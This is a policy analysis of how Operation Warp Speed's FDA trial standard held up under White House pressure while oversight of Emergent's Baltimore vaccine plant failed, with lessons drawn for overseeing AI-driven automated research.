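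Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to develop COVID-19 vaccines in 2020, is a useful addition because its most important check, independent trial review, stayed in place despite a tight deadline and a president who badly wanted results. One success is not enough to estimate a failure rate either. But the programme also had a serious failure, at a factory in Baltimore, so it allows a comparison of two checks under the same deadline.

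### How the programme saved time

A new vaccine had traditionally taken more than ten years to develop, according to *SARS-CoV-2 vaccines*, a review of the effort. HHS and the Defense Department announced Operation Warp Speed on 15 May 2020. They wanted 300 million doses, with the first available by January 2021. Americans began receiving an authorised vaccine on 14 December 2020.

A company normally tests a vaccine for safety in a small group (phase 1), then in a few hundred people at most (phase 2), and finally in thousands (phase 3). It usually delays large-scale production because the vaccine may fail. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) found that the companies saved time mainly by doing these steps in parallel. Every company that had reached phase 3 by January 2021 started it before finishing phase 1. One reviewed its data in three weeks before moving to phase 3, when such a review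 might normally take six months.

The government made early production possible by taking on much of the financial risk. It committed more than $18 billion to developing vaccines and buying hundreds of millions of doses before the trials ended. It also backed six vaccines based on several technologies, so the programme could continue if one of them failed.

Some of the shortcuts were scientific. At least half of the companies began testing on people before completing certain animal studies, and either ran those studies alongside the trials or relied on data from similar vaccines. One company did not look for the lowest effective dose. But all six collected early safety and antibody data from a small number of people before starting large trials, and the phase 3 trial remained the final test. The programme also set up a shared network of trial sites with harmonised protocols, which *Rapid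 Development of an Integrated Network Infrastructure* describes as a way to make the vaccines easier to compare.

If a vaccine failed in phase 3, the government would mostly lose money and throw away doses, so it was fairly safe to hurry everything around the trial.

### Who could see the results

In a phase 3 trial, researchers randomly assign volunteers to receive the vaccine or a placebo, then count how many in each group fall ill. The people conducting the trial should not know who received which while it runs, but an independent data and safety monitoring board has access to that information. *The rationale and study design of two phase II trials*, a paper about a liver drug, describes a typical board, made up of a statistician and specialist doctors who are independent of the company. They review the unblinded results at regular meetings and recommend that the company continue, change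 or stop the trial.

There are two main reasons to keep these results from the company. Staff who knew which volunteers had received the placebo might look harder for illness among them. The company could also keep checking the results and stop the trial when chance favoured the vaccine. If it checked a useless vaccine five times, using the usual 5% error rate each time, it would have about a 14% chance of finding an apparent effect. Researchers therefore fix the timing of any early analysis in advance and require stronger evidence from it.

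The board only advises, and the company still controls much of the trial. Pfizer designed and ran its own trial, collected and analysed the data, and wrote the paper. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then decided whether anyone outside the trial could have the vaccine.

FDA had told companies what it expected before it saw their results. FDA's *Development, authorization and licensure of vaccines to prevent COVID-19* (2020) asked for efficacy of at least 50%, with the lower end of the confidence interval above 30%. It also asked companies to follow at least half of the participants for at least two months after their last dose. Five or more severe cases in the placebo group would generally be enough to check whether the vaccine made the disease worse.

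The first two vaccines far exceeded the efficacy standard. *Safety and Efficacy of the BNT162b2 MRNA Covid-19 Vaccine* (Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness, 2020) gives the figures for the first.

| | Pfizer-BioNTech | Moderna |
|---|---|---|
| People in vaccine group | 21,720 | 15,210 |
| People in placebo group | 21,728 | 15,210 |
| COVID-19 cases, vaccine group | 8 | 11 |
| COVID-19 cases, placebo group | 162 | 185 |
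| Efficacy | 95% | 94.1% |
| 95% confidence interval | 90.3–97.6% | 89.3–96.8% |

Efficacy is the proportion of cases that the vaccine prevented. Because Pfizer's two groups were almost the same size, it is roughly 1 − 8/162, or 95%.

Even trials this large miss rare side effects, so the FDA also asked companies for a plan to monitor people after authorisation. Doctors later reported 11.1 severe allergic reactions per million doses of the Pfizer vaccine. At that rate, the roughly 43,000 doses in its trial would have produced about half a case.

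### The dispute over two months of follow-up

The FDA settled on two months in the summer of 2020 and told the companies informally. By September it was clear that this would probably push any authorisation past the presidential election on 3 November. President Trump had been calling for a vaccine to be ready before election day.

The House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis investigated what happened next. Its Democratic staff's report relies heavily on an interview with Stephen Hahn, the FDA commissioner at the time. Hahn said that when FDA sent its formal guidance for approval, the White House chief of staff, Mark Meadows, and other officials objected to the two months. On 23 September Trump called the guidance "a political move" and said the White House might not approve it.

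That same month, nine vaccine companies jointly pledged not to apply for authorisation until a phase 3 trial had shown that their vaccine was safe and effective. This made it harder for the White House to get an early authorisation, since the FDA could not authorise a vaccine that no company had submitted.

On 6 October, FDA published the two-month standard in an appendix to briefing papers for its outside advisory committee. It told the White House beforehand but did not ask for approval. Later that day, according to Hahn, Meadows called to say that the formal guidance could go out too. In GBH's *FDA Releases Long-Awaited COVID-19 Vaccine Guidance* (2020), two unnamed officials said instead that the guidance had simply gone through review and nobody had blocked it. Their account is hard to reconcile with Trump's public comments that night, when he called the standard "another political hit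 job".

White House officials objected that the standard could unreasonably delay vaccines, the Associated Press (2020) reported. This was a serious objection because hundreds of Americans were dying of COVID-19 every day. FDA answered that most side effects appear within about six weeks of vaccination, so a shorter follow-up could miss some of them. Krause and Gruber (2020), both senior FDA vaccine officials, added in *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines* that confidence in a vaccine would depend on how rigorously FDA had judged it. The agency's outside advisers also discussed the standard in public on 22 October, and the committee's consumer representative questioned the two-month period, according to Regulatory Focus' *FDA's COVID-19 vaccine adcomm raises questions*.

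Pfizer applied on 20 November, and the advisory committee met on 10 December. That evening Hahn told Meadows that FDA had decided to authorise the vaccine. The next morning Trump demanded on Twitter that Hahn release the vaccines "NOW", and Meadows reportedly told Hahn to resign if FDA did not act that day. FDA issued the authorisation on 11 December. The threat came after FDA's decision, though it may have brought the paperwork forward by a few hours. FDA authorised Moderna's vaccine later that month.

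FDA had been less careful in August, when it authorised convalescent plasma, a treatment made from the blood of recovered patients, the day before the Republican convention. Officials at NIH had warned that the evidence was weak, and FDA had not required a large placebo-controlled trial. Hahn then claimed that plasma would have saved 35 of every 100 sick people. The 35% was a relative reduction in deaths, so if ten of those 100 people would otherwise have died, plasma would have saved three or four. Hahn apologised the next day. FDA did much better under the same commissioner and president when it could cite a demanding test.

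### The factory in Baltimore

In May 2020 the government awarded Emergent BioSolutions a $628 million contract to support production of the Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca vaccines at its Bayview plant. Officials already knew the plant had serious problems, according to the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis' *The Coronavirus Vaccine Manufacturing Failures of Emergent BioSolutions* (2022), another report by Democratic staff.

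On 1 April 2020, BARDA, the part of HHS that funds emergency medicines, found "substantial evidence" that Emergent's plant did not meet manufacturing standards. FDA inspectors who visited that month found that workers lacked training for their particular jobs and that the plant did not separate areas well enough to prevent contamination. In June, FDA told Emergent that it was not ready for commercial production. A second BARDA audit that summer found three critical problems. The government nevertheless added $30 million to the contract on 23 July, and Emergent began commercial production within days.

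Microbes contaminated seven AstraZeneca batches in October and November. AstraZeneca sent its own staff to help and concluded that poor cleaning was partly to blame. In February 2021, about an hour before FDA inspectors toured the plant, employees removed tags that flagged a possible quality problem with two containers of Johnson & Johnson vaccine. They put the tags back that evening. An outside consultant wrote that they did this "to avoid drawing attention". Emergent said it had been "forthcoming with the FDA", according to KFF Health News' *Emergent Factory Hid Vaccine Troubles From FDA, Congressional Report Finds*.

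In March 2021, Johnson & Johnson found through testing that a batch of its vaccine was contaminated with AstraZeneca's. The government stopped production in April, and production of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine resumed in August. By May 2022, losses had reached nearly 400 million doses, including about 60 million that expired in quarantine. An August 2022 update by the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis (2022) added 135 million doses, bringing the total to 525 million.

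FDA released about 180 million doses from the plant after testing showed they were safe. This last check protected patients, but earlier checks had failed to prevent an enormous waste of vaccine. Peter Marks, FDA's head of vaccines, told investigators "Shame on us" for assuming that Emergent's experience would be enough.

### Why the trial standard held and plant oversight did not

| | Vaccine trials | Baltimore plant |
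|---|---|---|
| Who set the date? | Warp Speed, with the President pressing for a vaccine before the election | Warp Speed and the company contracts |
| Who reviewed the work? | Monitoring boards, FDA and its outside advisers | FDA, BARDA and the two vaccine companies |
| Could they stop it? | FDA could refuse authorisation | They could withhold approval, money or orders, but let production begin |
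| Could outsiders see it? | FDA published the standard and held public meetings | Most warnings were not public until 2021 or later |
| How long did correction take? | About two weeks, from Trump's attack on the guidance to its publication | About a year, from BARDA's first warning to the halt in production |

The biggest difference was probably legal. No company could distribute a vaccine until FDA authorised it, so the vaccine stayed in storage unless FDA acted. Emergent, however, could make doses at its plant before FDA had approved them for use, so production continued unless an official stopped it, which would have meant acting against the programme's own schedule.

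Publishing the two-month standard made it much harder to set aside. The guidance was nonbinding, as Roll Call noted, and FDA could legally have made an exception, but after the guidance was published on 6 October, everyone would have noticed one. In the Reactor Pilot Program, by contrast, DOE gave its new safety rules to companies months before the public could read them.

The FDA was not fully independent, because it belongs to HHS, one of the two departments that ran Warp Speed. Hahn later said the government should seriously consider making it independent of HHS. Advisers outside the government and the companies' pledge partly made up for this. BARDA had a more direct conflict of interest at the plant, because its department was paying for the capacity its auditors were criticising.

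The government also had more alternatives for vaccines than for factories. With six candidates, it could reject one and still have others. But two of the six relied on Emergent, and closing the plant would have disrupted both. Making both vaccines in the same building also meant that one could contaminate the other.

### How much of this applies to automated research?

The Warp Speed model applies best to medicines. Even if an AI system designs a drug in a week, the company still has to test it on people and get FDA approval before selling it in the United States. AI can speed up the early work without weakening those requirements, much as Warp Speed did.

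Most automated research has no such test at the end. The A-Lab's team did not need a licence to announce 41 new compounds, and chemists had not agreed beforehand on what evidence would prove that a compound was new. In the Genesis competition, teams assess their own progress. No single agency has to approve a new material, computer model or biological design before others use it.

DOE could borrow some of the method by having teams state before an experiment what would count as success, and having an outside group check whether they achieved it. That group could also hide known materials among the samples that a laboratory's software must identify, without telling the team which ones they were. The group could then directly measure how often the software reported a known material as a discovery.

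Testing every result this way would be too expensive. Pfizer's trial needed more than 43,000 people to test one vaccine, while the Genesis Mission selected 297 projects in its first year. It would make more sense to reserve outside tests for results the government plans to act on, such as a new weapon component or a discovery that would win a team several million dollars more.

A final test would come too late for the most dangerous experiments, because a pathogen could escape before the test and nobody could undo that. Warp Speed could rely on final trials because it could throw away its early doses if a trial failed.

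An autonomous laboratory's accident risk is more like the Baltimore plant's than a vaccine trial's, because the laboratory runs every day and its condition can get worse after an inspection. Emergent's contract already required good manufacturing practice, but HHS stopped paying only after the contamination in 2021. DOE could write contracts that automatically suspend work when a critical safety problem stays unresolved past a set date. An official would then have to give a written reason for letting the laboratory continue.
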